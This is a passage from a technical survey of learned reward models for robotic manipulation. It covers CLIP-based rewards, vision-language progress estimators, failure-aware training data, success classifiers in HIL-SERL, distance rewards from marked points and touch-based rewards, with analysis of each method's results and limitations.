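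Preparing the fine-tuning data took more work than writing a sentence to describe a task. The Meta-World recordings came from a million steps of random movement, and a program captioned them by checking the simulator's true state. Writing those checks is close to writing a reward by hand. FrankaKitchen needed 50 demonstrations for each of its five tasks, and even then the planner started with the gripper near the right object. On a physical robot, Ma and colleagues used the model to provide the visual input for imitation learning, so those trials didn't test its reward.

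### Rewarding movements

In *CLIP-Motion*, Dang and Edelkamp (2023) retrain CLIP to recognise what the robot is doing. They divide each task by hand into a sequence of movements and a final state. For pick-and-place, the movements are reaching for the puck, grasping it and moving it to the goal, and the final state is the puck near the goal.

Dang and Edelkamp give the image encoder two images, one from before an action and one from after it. To fit both, they duplicate the weights of the encoder's input layer and halve them. The fine-tuned model picks the description that best matches the pair. If the sequence has n descriptions, a match with the i-th earns a reward of i/n. In pick-and-place, reaching earns 0.25, grasping earns 0.5, and a movement that fits none of the descriptions earns 0.

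An agent can't collect the 0.25 by hovering beside the puck, because the reward depends on movement. If it alternately approaches and retreats, it averages about 0.125 per step, compared with 1 per step for keeping the puck at the goal.

Dang and Edelkamp trained agents on six Meta-World tasks, including pick-and-place and drawer opening, with three runs each. They report that the image-based reward outperformed both Meta-World's hand-written dense reward and their version of the reward by Mahmoudieh and colleagues, which recognises only the final state. A version that identified movements from the simulator's exact positions did best. The image-based version sometimes did much worse than this one because of errors in recognising movements.

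These results show that CLIP's architecture can support a useful reward even for pick-and-place, given enough task-specific training. But each task required 100,000 labelled image pairs, some from policies that had already learned the task. Someone who already has such a policy has much less need for the reward. The method could still be useful if a model trained in simulation worked on a physical robot, which the experiments don't test.

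### Training a new head on frozen encoders

Two more recent methods keep the encoders frozen but replace the cosine similarity with a trained network. *VITA* (Ziakas and Russo, 2025) uses 2,986 demonstrations of a robot arm moving objects in toy kitchens. Its network learns to predict how far through a demonstration each frame is, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The network also updates its weights slightly at every frame of a new video, so its output can depend on earlier frames.

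They measured how well the predictions followed the order of frames in held-out demonstrations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Order correlation |
|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.038 |
| CLIP similarity with goal-baseline regularization | 0.029 |
| Trained head on frozen CLIP, no memory | 0.251 |
| Trained head on frozen CLIP, with memory | 0.773 |
| VITA | 0.782 |

Plain similarity was almost unrelated to progress, and training a head on single frames helped only modestly. Adding memory helped much more. Some of that gain may reflect better estimates of progress, but a network with memory could also score well on this measure by tracking elapsed time. Ziakas and Russo try to discourage such shortcuts by training on short, visually varied segments.

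They also used VITA's estimates to train policies from recorded data on MT10, and report better results than with the simulator's dense rewards.

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) replaced CLIP with DINOv3, a vision model, and a separate text encoder. They trained a small head to rank images by the simulator's dense rewards. The head receives two camera views, each 512 pixels wide, and uses the patch vectors, which keep spatial information that pooling loses. The training data covered 24 tasks and about 810,000 images.

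On new recordings of the training tasks, the head ranked more than 80 per cent of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was lower for larger differences, partly because the model couldn't detect exactly when an object had slipped from the gripper.

Krack and colleagues then trained agents on eight of these tasks, adding the learned reward to a sparse task reward through potential-based shaping. Agents could solve most of the tasks with either the learned reward or the simulator's dense reward, but not with the sparse reward alone. The exception was assembly, in which the robot has to fit a ring over a peg. Agents failed at it even with the simulator's dense reward, so their failure is only weak evidence of how precise the learned reward is.

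The head was much less reliable on a task outside its training data. It had trained on opening a drawer but not on closing one, and its accuracy at ranking pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Krack and colleagues attribute the fall to the simulator's reward for closing a drawer, which is almost always zero during random movement. On expert episodes, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72. But an agent learning from scratch starts with nearly random movement, where the predictions for the new task were worst.

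## Models trained to judge task progress

Krack and colleagues trained a reward on 24 tasks, but on a new task it ranked images of random movement about as well as guessing. Training newer models on many robots and tasks at once is meant to avoid this problem. Most are generative vision-language models trained further on robot recordings. Unlike CLIP, these models can process several images together with the instruction. They can return a success verdict, a progress score or a choice between two images.

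### What extra frames can add

Two successive images can show whether a peg is going into a hole or coming out, if the camera resolves the movement. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* describes progress as a hidden state that depends on history, because a single image may not show which steps the robot has already done or undone.

Some models judge progress from the last few frames, or from every frame since the episode began. Others compare an image from before a movement with one from after it. A model can also use the complete recording, which provides the most evidence, but its score then comes too late to stop or correct the robot.

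These models' outputs vary as much as their inputs. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* catalogues 114 methods and finds that "reward" can mean a success probability, a completion percentage, a preference or an expected return. These are not interchangeable. When a robot drops an object, for example, the completion percentage should fall, but the expected return can stay high if the robot is likely to recover.

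More frames don't guarantee a finer reward either. RoboReward, a 2026 model, grades a whole episode from 1 to 5, and another model described below gives progress in tenths. If the last 10 mm of an insertion make up a tenth of the task, a scale in tenths covers them with a single step.

### Early steps: preferences and shuffled frames

RL-VLM-F (2024) replaced scores with comparisons. A frozen generative model looks at two images and picks the one that better fits the goal. A second model then learns a number u for each image that accounts for these choices. Methods of this kind commonly assume that the generative model prefers image A to image B with probability

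$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Random errors in the comparisons do little harm. If the generative model picks the better image 95 per cent of the time, the fitted rewards for the two images differ by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. At 80 per cent the difference shrinks to 1.4, but the better image still gets the higher reward. More comparisons can't correct a systematic error, such as a consistent preference for a jammed peg over an aligned one. RL-VLM-F also needs a separate reward model for each task.

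GVL, from the same year, shuffles the frames of a video and then prompts a frozen generative model to estimate how complete the task is in each one. If the frames were in order, the model could give each one a higher percentage than the last, regardless of its content. Shuffling prevents this, although the arm's position may still indicate how late a frame comes.

Shuffling the frames can also make a model's judgments less accurate. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tested GVL with a recent generative model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same model told gains from losses better when it received the frames in order, and better still when it compared them two at a time.

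### Adding up small changes

Robo-Dopamine (2025) compares images from before and after a movement, with pictures of the start and the goal for reference. It returns a signed change H between −1 and 1. A positive change covers part of the remaining distance, and a negative one removes part of the progress so far. With p for progress, the update is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} p + H(1-p) & \text{if } H \ge 0 \\ p + Hp & \text{if } H < 0 \end{cases}$$

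For example, if a robot drops its object when progress is at 0.6 and the model returns −0.5, progress falls to 0.3. The score can therefore reflect setbacks, unlike a count of completed movements.

Small errors can accumulate. If the model returns +0.01 at each comparison for a robot that hasn't moved, the robot's estimated progress will rise from 0 to 0.39 after 50 comparisons. The pictures of the start and the goal give the model a fixed reference, which may limit this drift.

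### Large Reward Models and labels from video time

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three models from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open generative model. One picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, another estimates progress in tenths, and the third decides whether the task is finished. The training episodes came from 24 collections, of which 20 were recorded on real robots, two showed people handling objects and two were simulated. The team took 11 evenly spaced frames from each episode and labelled them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

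On held-out frames, training lowered the average error of the progress estimates from 0.378 to 0.302. Answering 0.5 every time would give a lower average error, 0.27, if the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 levels, as the training frames were. Some of the error may come from the labels, because they are based on elapsed time, which keeps increasing when a robot pauses halfway through. Training hardly changed the accuracy of the success verdicts, which rose from 69.2 to 69.4 per cent.

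The progress model did better when tested against the simulator's measurements, which are a stronger test than video time because they are based on the true state. On 80 recorded attempts, the model ordered 80 per cent of pairs correctly when the attempts came from the starting policy, and 93 per cent when they came from a policy with further training.

Wu and colleagues then used the models as rewards on simulated tasks from ManiSkill. For each reward, they started with a policy trained by imitation and trained it for about 768,000 more steps.

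| Reward for further training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Large Reward Models, success verdict | 57.0% |
| Large Reward Models, comparison | 56.6% |
| Sum of these three | 55.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL, success verdict | 57.6% |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL, progress | 54.4% |
| Robometer, progress | 57.4% |
| RoboReward | 53.4% |
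| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Even the simulator's own reward added only 5 points, so a learned reward had little room to show an advantage. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by 1 to 3 points, so the ranking could change with new training runs. The comparison doesn't include a CLIP reward.

These models are also slow. A progress query takes about 0.36 seconds, so the program queries the model only every ten steps and reuses the last score in between. A brief contact can be over before the next query. If run one at a time, the 76,800 queries for a training run would take nearly eight hours. The comparison model, which writes out its reasoning, needs about 7 seconds per query, or more than six days in total.

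On physical robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress scores to choose which recorded attempts the policy should imitate. They recorded 60 attempts per task, scored up to ten frames from each, and averaged the three highest scores. They repeated the best attempts in the training data, cut others off shortly after their scores peaked, and discarded the rest. The table shows the number of successes in 60 trials.

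| Task | Starting policy | Chosen by untrained Qwen3-VL | Chosen by Large Reward Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The trained model helped on every task, while the untrained one hurt performance on two. Three of the gains were only 7 to 11 trials, and on the tissue task, which improved most, the untrained model did slightly better. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained on attempts that a person had marked as successful, so it doesn't show whether progress scores add anything to a simple success label.

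### ProcVLM and labels from task stages

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) object to progress labels based on time in *ProcVLM*, because a robot can spend many steps retrying a grasp. They had a large generative model divide about 400,000 episodes from 30 collections into stages. Each stage's share of the total progress depends on its length, within limits that keep very short stages from receiving almost none. Within a stage, progress rises with the visual change from frame to frame.

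This could help with insertion. Suppose a task has four stages, and insertion takes 5 per cent of the time while the other three split the rest equally. A label based on time gives insertion 5 per cent of the progress. The limits set its weight to 0.75 and the others' to 1.25, so its share rises to 0.75/4.5, or about 17 per cent. Small visual changes also count for more, since the method measures them relative to the total change in their stage.

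However, the formula only adds visual change. When a robot reaches for a peg and misses, the image still changes, so the label rises during the failed attempt.

ProcVLM is a fairly small model, with about 2 billion parameters, that lists the remaining actions and then estimates progress. On simulated tasks excluded from its training, its scores had an order correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.72 for Robo-Dopamine and 0.53 for Robometer, a model trained on more than a million episodes. Robo-Dopamine received a blank picture instead of one of its usual inputs, so the small difference between their scores doesn't show that ProcVLM is better.

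Feng and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning on two simulated tasks, after adapting each reward model to them. Policies trained with rewards from ProcVLM and Robometer did about equally well at placing a container on a plate. ProcVLM's rewards produced the best policy for moving a can to a pot, while Robo-Dopamine's barely improved on the starting policy.

In an experiment with a physical robot that stacked bowls, ProcVLM's scores determined which parts of 50 demonstrations were marked as useful. The resulting policy's success score was 62.5 per cent after 5,000 training steps, compared with 37.5 per cent for ordinary imitation. After 10,000 steps, the gap had narrowed, with scores of 83.3 and 70.8 per cent respectively.

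### Why training needs failed episodes

If every training episode succeeds after about 100 frames, and each frame's label is its position in the video, a model that counts frames will give frame 80 a score of 0.8 and nearly always be right. Used as a reward, it would also give 0.8 to a robot that had spent 80 frames pressing a peg against the rim of the hole.

A model that sees only one frame can't judge progress by counting frames, but it can use the arm's position as a similar shortcut. In successful recordings, an arm lowered over the hole is always holding a peg, so training on them never penalises a high score for an empty gripper in the same place.

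Failures are scarce in robot datasets, so developers often create them by altering successful examples. ReWiND (2025) plays videos backwards to teach its model that scores can fall. RoboReward cuts successful episodes short and gives them partial grades, and also pairs videos with the wrong instructions. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticize such edits for containing no missed grasps, collisions or dropped objects.

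A program generates failures in simulation. It places an object and a container at random, proposes up to 50 grasps and plans a path for one that is feasible. The simulator's state then shows when the robot is reaching, grasping, lifting, moving or placing. The program produces six types of failure by disturbing the choice of grasp or the planned path in one of these phases. The progress label, which needs no human annotation, drops after a failure and rises again if the robot recovers.

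The resulting dataset has 27,000 episodes. The model trained on it identifies whether the robot is on course or in a particular kind of failure, then scores the current moment. Fang and colleagues report that it predicts progress better than general-purpose models and earlier robot reward models, in simulation and on real robots. They also used its rewards for planning and reinforcement learning. The method still requires someone to anticipate the failures, and a model may learn quirks of the simulated disturbances that real mistakes don't share.

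The benefit of including failed examples is less clear than the reason for including them. Feng and colleagues adapted ProcVLM to new tasks on a real robot with one successful demonstration per task, then repeated this with one example of each failure type added. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, success detection rose from 0.67 to 0.79 with the successful demonstrations, and only to 0.81 with the failures as well. ProcVLM's earlier training probably explains part of this, because without it the model reached only 0.59 after seeing a successful demonstration.

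### Tracking mistakes and recovery

Wang and colleagues used their recordings of real mistakes to train REMORA, a progress model for parcel handling and bottle scanning. During a marked mistake, the target score falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if that would take it below zero. It then climbs back towards the end of the stage.

This rule can understate a setback. The marked mistakes in the bottle task last 55 frames on average. If progress had been rising by 0.0025 per frame and stood at 0.7 when the robot dropped the bottle, a mistake of that length would lower the target only to 0.56, even if the robot had to start again from the grasp.

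REMORA reduces noise by keeping a running memory of earlier images and by predicting a probability for each of 201 progress levels instead of a single number. If an image could show progress near 0.2 or 0.7, averaging would give 0.45, which fits neither stage, so REMORA picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate.

On the bottle task, this choice gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 for the median of the predicted distribution. It did not help on the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test episodes contained a mistake. REMORA had a lower average error on both tasks than SARM, an earlier model trained on the same targets, but SARM ordered the bottle frames slightly better.

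The published comparison doesn't give the error on mistake frames separately. These frames make up about 3 per cent of the labelled frames in the bottle task, so overestimating progress by 0.2 on all of them would add only about 0.006 to the task's average error.

### A benchmark where scores have to fall

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* offers the broadest test so far, RRM-Bench-1K. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies, so the failures occurred naturally. People marked completed steps, failed attempts and lost progress, and a program converted the marks into a reference score that falls when the robot undoes something. The score falls at least once in more than half of the videos.

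The survey tested 27 models and settings, some built for robots and others general-purpose. The table gives a selection. "Order" measures whether scores rise with time in successful videos. "Final ranking" measures whether the final scores correctly rank attempts at the same task. "Falls" is an F1 score for detecting losses of progress from one second to the next, which is high only if a model catches most losses and raises few false alarms.

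| Model | Order | Final ranking | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| TOPReward | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| ProcVLM | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| SOLE-R1, which reasons before scoring | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
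| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| VLAC-Cut, trained on failures and recoveries | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, frames in order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

About nine in ten changes in the reference score are increases, so a model that always predicted a decrease would get about 0.18 in the last column. RoboReward and Large Reward Models score lower than this, and ProcVLM scores barely higher, although its training data included Table30, one of the benchmark's two task collections.

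Coarse scales account for some of the low scores. If a one-minute task progresses steadily, even a model that tracks it perfectly in steps of a tenth would give an unchanged score for about five seconds out of six, and the benchmark counts an unchanged score as a miss. Noise is also a problem. When progress is rising, the median robot-specific model gives a falling score a quarter of the time. In every 100 changes, that produces more than 20 false falls, compared with about 10 real ones.

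GPT-6.1 Sol did best, although it had no special training as a robot reward model. It caught only about a quarter of the falls in progress, but 74 per cent of its reports of a fall were correct. When it compared two images at a time, it caught 36 per cent of falls, but only a third of its reports were correct. The way a model is questioned therefore affects both how many falls it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

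Larger versions of the same robot-specific model scored about the same as smaller ones. Extra camera views helped more, raising the score of the 4B version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 on falls from 0.24 to 0.32. When the camera didn't show the decisive part of the scene, nearly every model did worse, and none had a way to indicate that the view was insufficient.

The benchmark doesn't include a CLIP-style reward, so it can't show how much these models improve on one. The most direct comparisons are the tests of VITA and VLP described earlier, in which the trained models clearly outperformed plain CLIP.

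### False positives and confidence thresholds

Some failures look much like success. For example, a robot may wipe a table without removing the stain, or place an object neatly in the wrong container. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* measured how many such failures received a final score at least as high as the median successful attempt. With TOPReward and two versions of VLAC, at least half did. About half of the successful attempts also reach the median, so these scores don't separate success from failure at that cut-off. Far fewer failures scored that high with GPT-6.1 Sol or Robometer.

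One way to reduce false positives is to require a confident answer. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, ask a generative model whether the robot in a video has completed the instruction. With τ for the video and l for the instruction, the reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \tau, l) > \alpha\big]$$

A higher threshold α makes the judge stricter. Qwen3-VL-4B wasn't accurate enough without further training, so it was fine-tuned on real attempts that people had marked as successes or failures.

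The benefit of a strict threshold depends on how often the robot succeeds. The numbers below are invented, for 1,000 attempts.

| True successes | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, lenient threshold | 95% | 20% | 33% |
| 300, strict threshold | 80% | 5% | 13% |
| 50, strict threshold | 80% | 5% | 54% |

In the last row, the judge is no worse than before, but attempts fail so often that it accepts more failures than successes. A robot just starting to learn insertion would be in this position.

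Guo and colleagues use the judge to filter simulated attempts. A video model predicts what the cameras would record, and the policy then imitates the attempts the judge accepts. This adds another source of false positives, because the predicted video may show a success that the same actions wouldn't achieve in reality. To reduce these false successes, they trained the video model on real attempts, including failures.

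Training raised the policy's success rate on five kinds of contact-rich task by 39.2 percentage points. The imagined attempts contributed 11.6 of those points. People had labelled the real attempts, so the automatic judge can have contributed only to those 11.6 points.

Filtering recordings demands less of a reward model than reinforcement learning does. A filter only has to rank finished attempts. In RRM-Bench-1K, the tenth of attempts that RoboReward scored highest contained about twice the usual share of full successes, even though the model missed nearly every fall. In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to produce whatever the model overrates. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that in a 2026 test called CriticHack, training against a frozen learned reward could raise both task success and wrong-object failures. The survey concludes that none of the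 models it tested is yet reliable enough to reward every step.

### Results on fine tasks

None of the physical tasks in these policy experiments is a tight insertion, and the closest are stacking tasks. Choosing recordings with Large Reward Models raised success at stacking a can on a cube from 43 to 55 per cent, and ProcVLM helped a robot stack bowls. A can may stay on a cube even if it lands several millimetres off centre, and bowls tend to guide each other into place, so neither result shows that the scores can detect errors as small as the clearance around a peg.

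Guo and colleagues' tasks included drawing a circle and erasing marks from a whiteboard, which require the robot to keep a tool in contact with a surface. But the pen leaves a visible line, so the result can be judged afterwards from a camera image, without measuring force. A peg that jams under too much pressure may leave no visible trace.

The failures in *DenseReward* don't cover this case either. Its phases end when the robot releases an object at the goal, and none is specifically for fitting one part into another. In RRM-Bench-1K, the nearest equivalent to a peg beside its hole is an object in the wrong place. General-purpose models detected drops far more readily than wrong placements, and even the robot-specific models that were best at detecting wrong placements missed at least half of them.

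## Rewards in contact-rich learning on physical robots

Physical robots have learned by trial and error to plug in computer memory and fit a timing belt over pulleys. Their reward came from an image classifier trained on roughly a thousand labelled pictures of each task, not from a text description.

### A success classifier for each task

The robots are part of HIL-SERL, a system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, since published in *Science Robotics*. To build a classifier, an operator steers the robot through the task and presses a button when the task is complete. This takes about five minutes and typically yields 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A small network pretrained on ordinary photographs turns each image into features, and two further layers learn to distinguish success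 from failure.

During training, the robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier recognises success and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for using the gripper in tasks that involve grasping. The one exception is knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, where a person judges each attempt instead of the classifier.

The classifiers were 95 to 99 per cent accurate, but always answering "failure" would be 83 per cent accurate on a set with 1,000 failures and 200 successes. A classifier with 97 per cent accuracy on that set would make 36 errors, enough to miss 18 per cent of the successes or accept 3.6 per cent of the failures. For some tasks, Luo and colleagues collected extra examples of whichever error the classifier was making.

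The network receives images only 128 pixels wide, compared with 224 for many CLIP models. But the cameras are on the wrist or beside the task, and the program first crops their images to the relevant area. If a crop covers 10 cm, each pixel covers about 0.8 mm. The classifier's labelled training images also include nearly inserted parts, which web captions rarely describe. A camera can evidently confirm many finished insertions when it is close enough and the model has been trained on suitable examples.

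The classifier receives no force readings, even though force matters in these tasks. If the robot presses a memory card slightly too hard, the card tilts in the gripper and the insertion fails. The robot then gets no reward, so it can learn to press more gently without a separate penalty for force. In most of the contact-rich tasks, the policy does receive force and torque readings, which help it choose its next movement.

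The robot's controller also protects the parts. It pulls the arm towards a target position like a spring, and it limits how far away that target can be. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 5 mm, for example, the spring can pull with at most 5 newtons. The robot can therefore explore without damaging the parts, whatever the reward is.

A yes-or-no reward also gives the robot nothing for hovering beside the socket, and discounting makes a later success worth less. With the discount factor of 0.97 used for the memory card and ten steps per second, success after 4.8 seconds, the average time for HIL-SERL, is worth about 0.23 at the start of the episode. Success after 8.3 seconds, the average for a policy trained by imitation, is worth about 0.08.

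HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on every individual task. The table gives its training time and the success rate of imitation learning for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Classifier accuracy | Training time | Success by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 97% | 1.5 hours | 29% |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 95% | 1 hour | 79% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 96% | 2.5 hours | 26% |
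| Press a cable into a clip | 97% | 1.25 hours | 95% |
| Mount the top of a shelf | 95% | 1 hour | 35% |
| Attach a car dashboard panel | 98% | 2 hours | 41% |
| Fit a timing belt | 96% | 6 hours | 2% |

Even after 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The robots also built a complete shelf in ten out of ten attempts, and a computer started up after a robot carried out the four motherboard tasks in sequence.

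### The part played by demonstrations and corrections

Before training, the operator usually demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. During training, the operator can take over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck, then return control to the policy. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves. Half of each training batch comes from the robot's own experience and half from a store of the operator's demonstrations and corrections.

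Luo and colleagues warn that if a human operator repeatedly takes over for long stretches and completes the task, the agent will overestimate the reward it can expect, which can destabilise training.

They also tested what happens without some of these elements. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training method | Memory card | Dashboard panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, no human data | 0 | 0 |
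| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48 | 0 |
| Demonstrations and corrections, imitation only | 29 | 41 |
| Reward, demonstrations and corrections | 100 | 100 |

The reward was useless on its own because the robot never reached a first success, as in Fu and colleagues' peg-insertion experiments. Ten times as many demonstrations did not make up for a lack of corrections. A policy that only imitated a comparable number of demonstrations and corrections did much worse than one that also learned from the reward.

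Similarity rewards are supposed to guide the robot to its first success. In HIL-SERL, a person provides that guidance, so the reward only has to identify success. Its results therefore don't show that a yes-or-no reward is better than a graded one for a robot learning without human help.

Luo and colleagues also tested the robots under fairly controlled conditions, with limited variation and no unstructured environments. The memory card's starting position, for example, varied by 4 cm in each horizontal direction and its rotation by 6 degrees. Each new task also needs its own classifier and training run.

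A fixed classifier may become less reliable when the lighting or the objects change. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026) addresses this by updating the reward from occasional human feedback while the robot learns. On six physical tasks, it reports 28.0 per cent less human effort than the comparison methods and a 47.6 per cent smaller drop in performance when conditions changed.

### Rewards from distances to marked points

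A generative vision-language model can supply a graded reward by marking where the robot should go. *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls its method KAGI. In the expanded 2025 version, a segmentation model first outlines the relevant objects in a view from above, and the program places five candidate points on each object. The program also draws a six-by-six grid over this image and labelled height lines over a side view.

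GPT-4o receives both images with the instruction. It chooses a point to grasp and a target point, then lists the tiles and heights that the gripper should pass through. The program takes the centre of each tile as a waypoint. At every step, it finds the waypoint nearest the gripper and measures the distance d to the one after it. The reward is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \tanh\big(\lambda(d - \varphi)\big)\Big)$$

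where tanh is a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. The constant λ sets how sharply the reward changes, and φ is the distance at which it equals one half. If a separate success classifier reports that the task is complete, the reward is 1 instead. That classifier is another generative model, MiniGPT-4, fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task.

A reward based on distance can respond to much smaller movements than one based on image-text similarity. On the physical robot, Lee and colleagues measured the distance d to the waypoint in an image 640 pixels wide, with λ = 0.02 and φ = 100. If the image covers a width of 1 m, moving 5 mm towards the waypoint shortens d by 3.2 pixels. When d is about 100 pixels, this raises the reward by 0.03, regardless of the lighting or the texture of the table. The same movement may change CLIP's score less than a shadow does.

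Lee and colleagues pretrained each policy on demonstrations and a public robot dataset, then continued training on a physical arm. Policies given all 100 successful demonstrations trained for 30,000 more steps, and those given only 20 trained for 45,000 more. The table shows the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Success reward, full set | With distances, full set | Success reward, reduced set | With distances, reduced set |
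|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncover a cube | 80 | 80 | 50 | 75 |
| Sweep almonds | 70 | 80 | 55 | 80 |
| Move a spatula to a plate | 45 | 65 | 30 | 60 |
| Stack 3 cm cubes | 25 | 45 | 15 | 40 |

Across the four tasks, using distances raised successes from 44 to 54 out of 80 with the full set of demonstrations, and from 30 to 51 with the reduced set. The benefit is clearer with fewer demonstrations, partly because the success classifier was less accurate with less training data. To limit false positives, Lee and colleagues then required a positive result from the classifier on four versions of the question.

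The first version of the study, from 2024, provides weaker evidence. Its only new physical task was moving the spatula. Lee and colleagues report success rates of 45 per cent with distances and 40 per cent without, a difference of one attempt in 20. With fewer demonstrations and 35,000 steps, the rates were 40 per cent with distances and 15 per cent without.

The distances also changed how the robot moved. Without them, the spatula policy often dropped the spatula from a height and kept moving, whereas with them it lowered the spatula and stayed above the plate.

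### What a distance reward can get wrong

KAGI chooses waypoints far more coarsely than it measures distance. In a 1 m view, each tile is about 167 mm wide, so its centre can be more than 80 mm from the place the robot needs to reach. The reward also levels off close to the waypoint. It rises by 0.38 as d falls from 100 to 50 pixels, but by less than 0.01 over the last 10 pixels, or 16 mm.

Another problem is that, under the published formula's rule for changing waypoints, a robot could collect more reward by stopping just before the halfway point between two waypoints than by continuing. Suppose the gripper is moving across a row of tiles, each 107 pixels wide. Just before the halfway point, the next waypoint is 53 pixels away and the reward is 0.87. Past that point, the target moves one tile further on, to 160 pixels away, and the reward falls to 0.08.

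This may help explain why, in a simulated sorting task, distances alone did worse than the success reward or the combination of the two. Another reason is that the reward measures the gripper's position, so an empty gripper can score as well as one holding the object. Lee and colleagues' method can also track a point on the object, but they say better tracking and handling of hidden objects would help.

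If a vision-language model marks a point 5 mm to the left of a hole, the distance reward is highest at that point, and further training will take the robot there more reliably. A similarity reward might differ little between the marked point and the hole, whereas the distance reward steers the robot precisely to the wrong position. The robot then depends on demonstrations, random exploration or corrections to find the hole.

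Lee and colleagues measured how much misplaced points worsen the performance of MOKA, a method that plans movements from points marked by the vision-language model and carries them out without further learning. They first placed the objects exactly where they had been when the model marked the points, then moved the objects slightly.

| Task | MOKA, exact positions | MOKA, objects moved slightly | KAGI |
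|---|---|---|---|
| Uncover a cube | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Sweep almonds | 100% | 65% | 80% |
| Move a spatula to a plate | 70% | 30% | 65% |
| Stack 3 cm cubes | 60% | 15% | 45% |

MOKA outperformed KAGI when the objects were in the right place, so the marked points were often good enough to follow directly. But small displacements caused many failures for MOKA. KAGI can recover from some of these errors because its policy reacts to new images and learns from the success reward. The experiment tests the points as a plan to follow, but doesn't measure what happens when KAGI's reward uses wrong points.

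A more recent method, *ReLAM*, learns from videos to predict a series of intermediate keypoints, then rewards a policy for reaching them. This avoids the fixed grid, but the reward still depends on the predicted points being correct.

*Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) trains a robot hand in a simulator and rewards it for bringing its fingers close to chosen contact points and the object close to its target. Training there avoids errors in locating the points because the program can read every position directly.

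*InsertAnything* (2026) applies a similar idea to precision insertion and transfers the resulting policies to physical robots without real demonstrations or further training. Its reward has separate terms for sideways alignment, rotation and depth, and the reward for depth depends on how well the part is aligned. This addresses the problem of a jammed peg scoring well because it is close to the bottom of the hole. The policy also receives force readings from the fingertips. Someone still has to define the alignment for each kind of part.

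### Adding touch to the reward

During an insertion, touch can provide information that a camera misses. *PACE* (2026), a study of insertion policies, describes a connector with 0.1 mm of clearance whose three pins disappear from view as they approach their holes. Before the pins jam, small sideways forces indicate that they are misaligned.

*Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2020) describes rewards learned from camera images and wrist force readings for inserting a peg and a USB plug. The experiments were in simulation, and the peg had a fairly generous clearance of 2.4 mm.

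*TaRL* (Wu, Chang et al., 2026) learns a reward from touch alone. A sensor on each of the gripper's two fingers records how the sensor's surface deforms in three dimensions. A network receives up to 16 of these recordings from the episode so far and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The training target at step t of a successful demonstration with T steps is t/T. The target is 0 throughout a failed demonstration and falls when a successful one is played backwards.

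The network has the same design as ReWiND, the progress model that learns from reversed videos, but receives touch recordings instead of camera images. This makes the comparison between touch and vision unusually direct. Both rewards can be added to the task reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{touch}} + \beta\, r_{\text{vision}}$$

In simulation, the task reward already covered reaching, lifting, moving and placing the object, but not a stable grasp or precise contact. Without the vision reward, adding the touch reward raised success at threading a nut from 34 to 56 per cent.

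Wu and colleagues then compared the two rewards on peg insertion, gear assembly and nut threading. The vision model trained on several object positions gave successful episodes a reward about 0.5 higher than failed ones, but the gap fell to 0.1 when objects were in new positions. The touch model was trained on a single position and still separated successes from failures at other positions, probably because a peg feels much the same in the gripper wherever it is on the table.

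In one successful gear assembly, the vision reward rose quickly but stopped when the gripper reached the gear, while the touch reward kept increasing until the task was finished. Compared with vision alone, using both rewards sped up learning and substantially raised the success rate for peg insertion.

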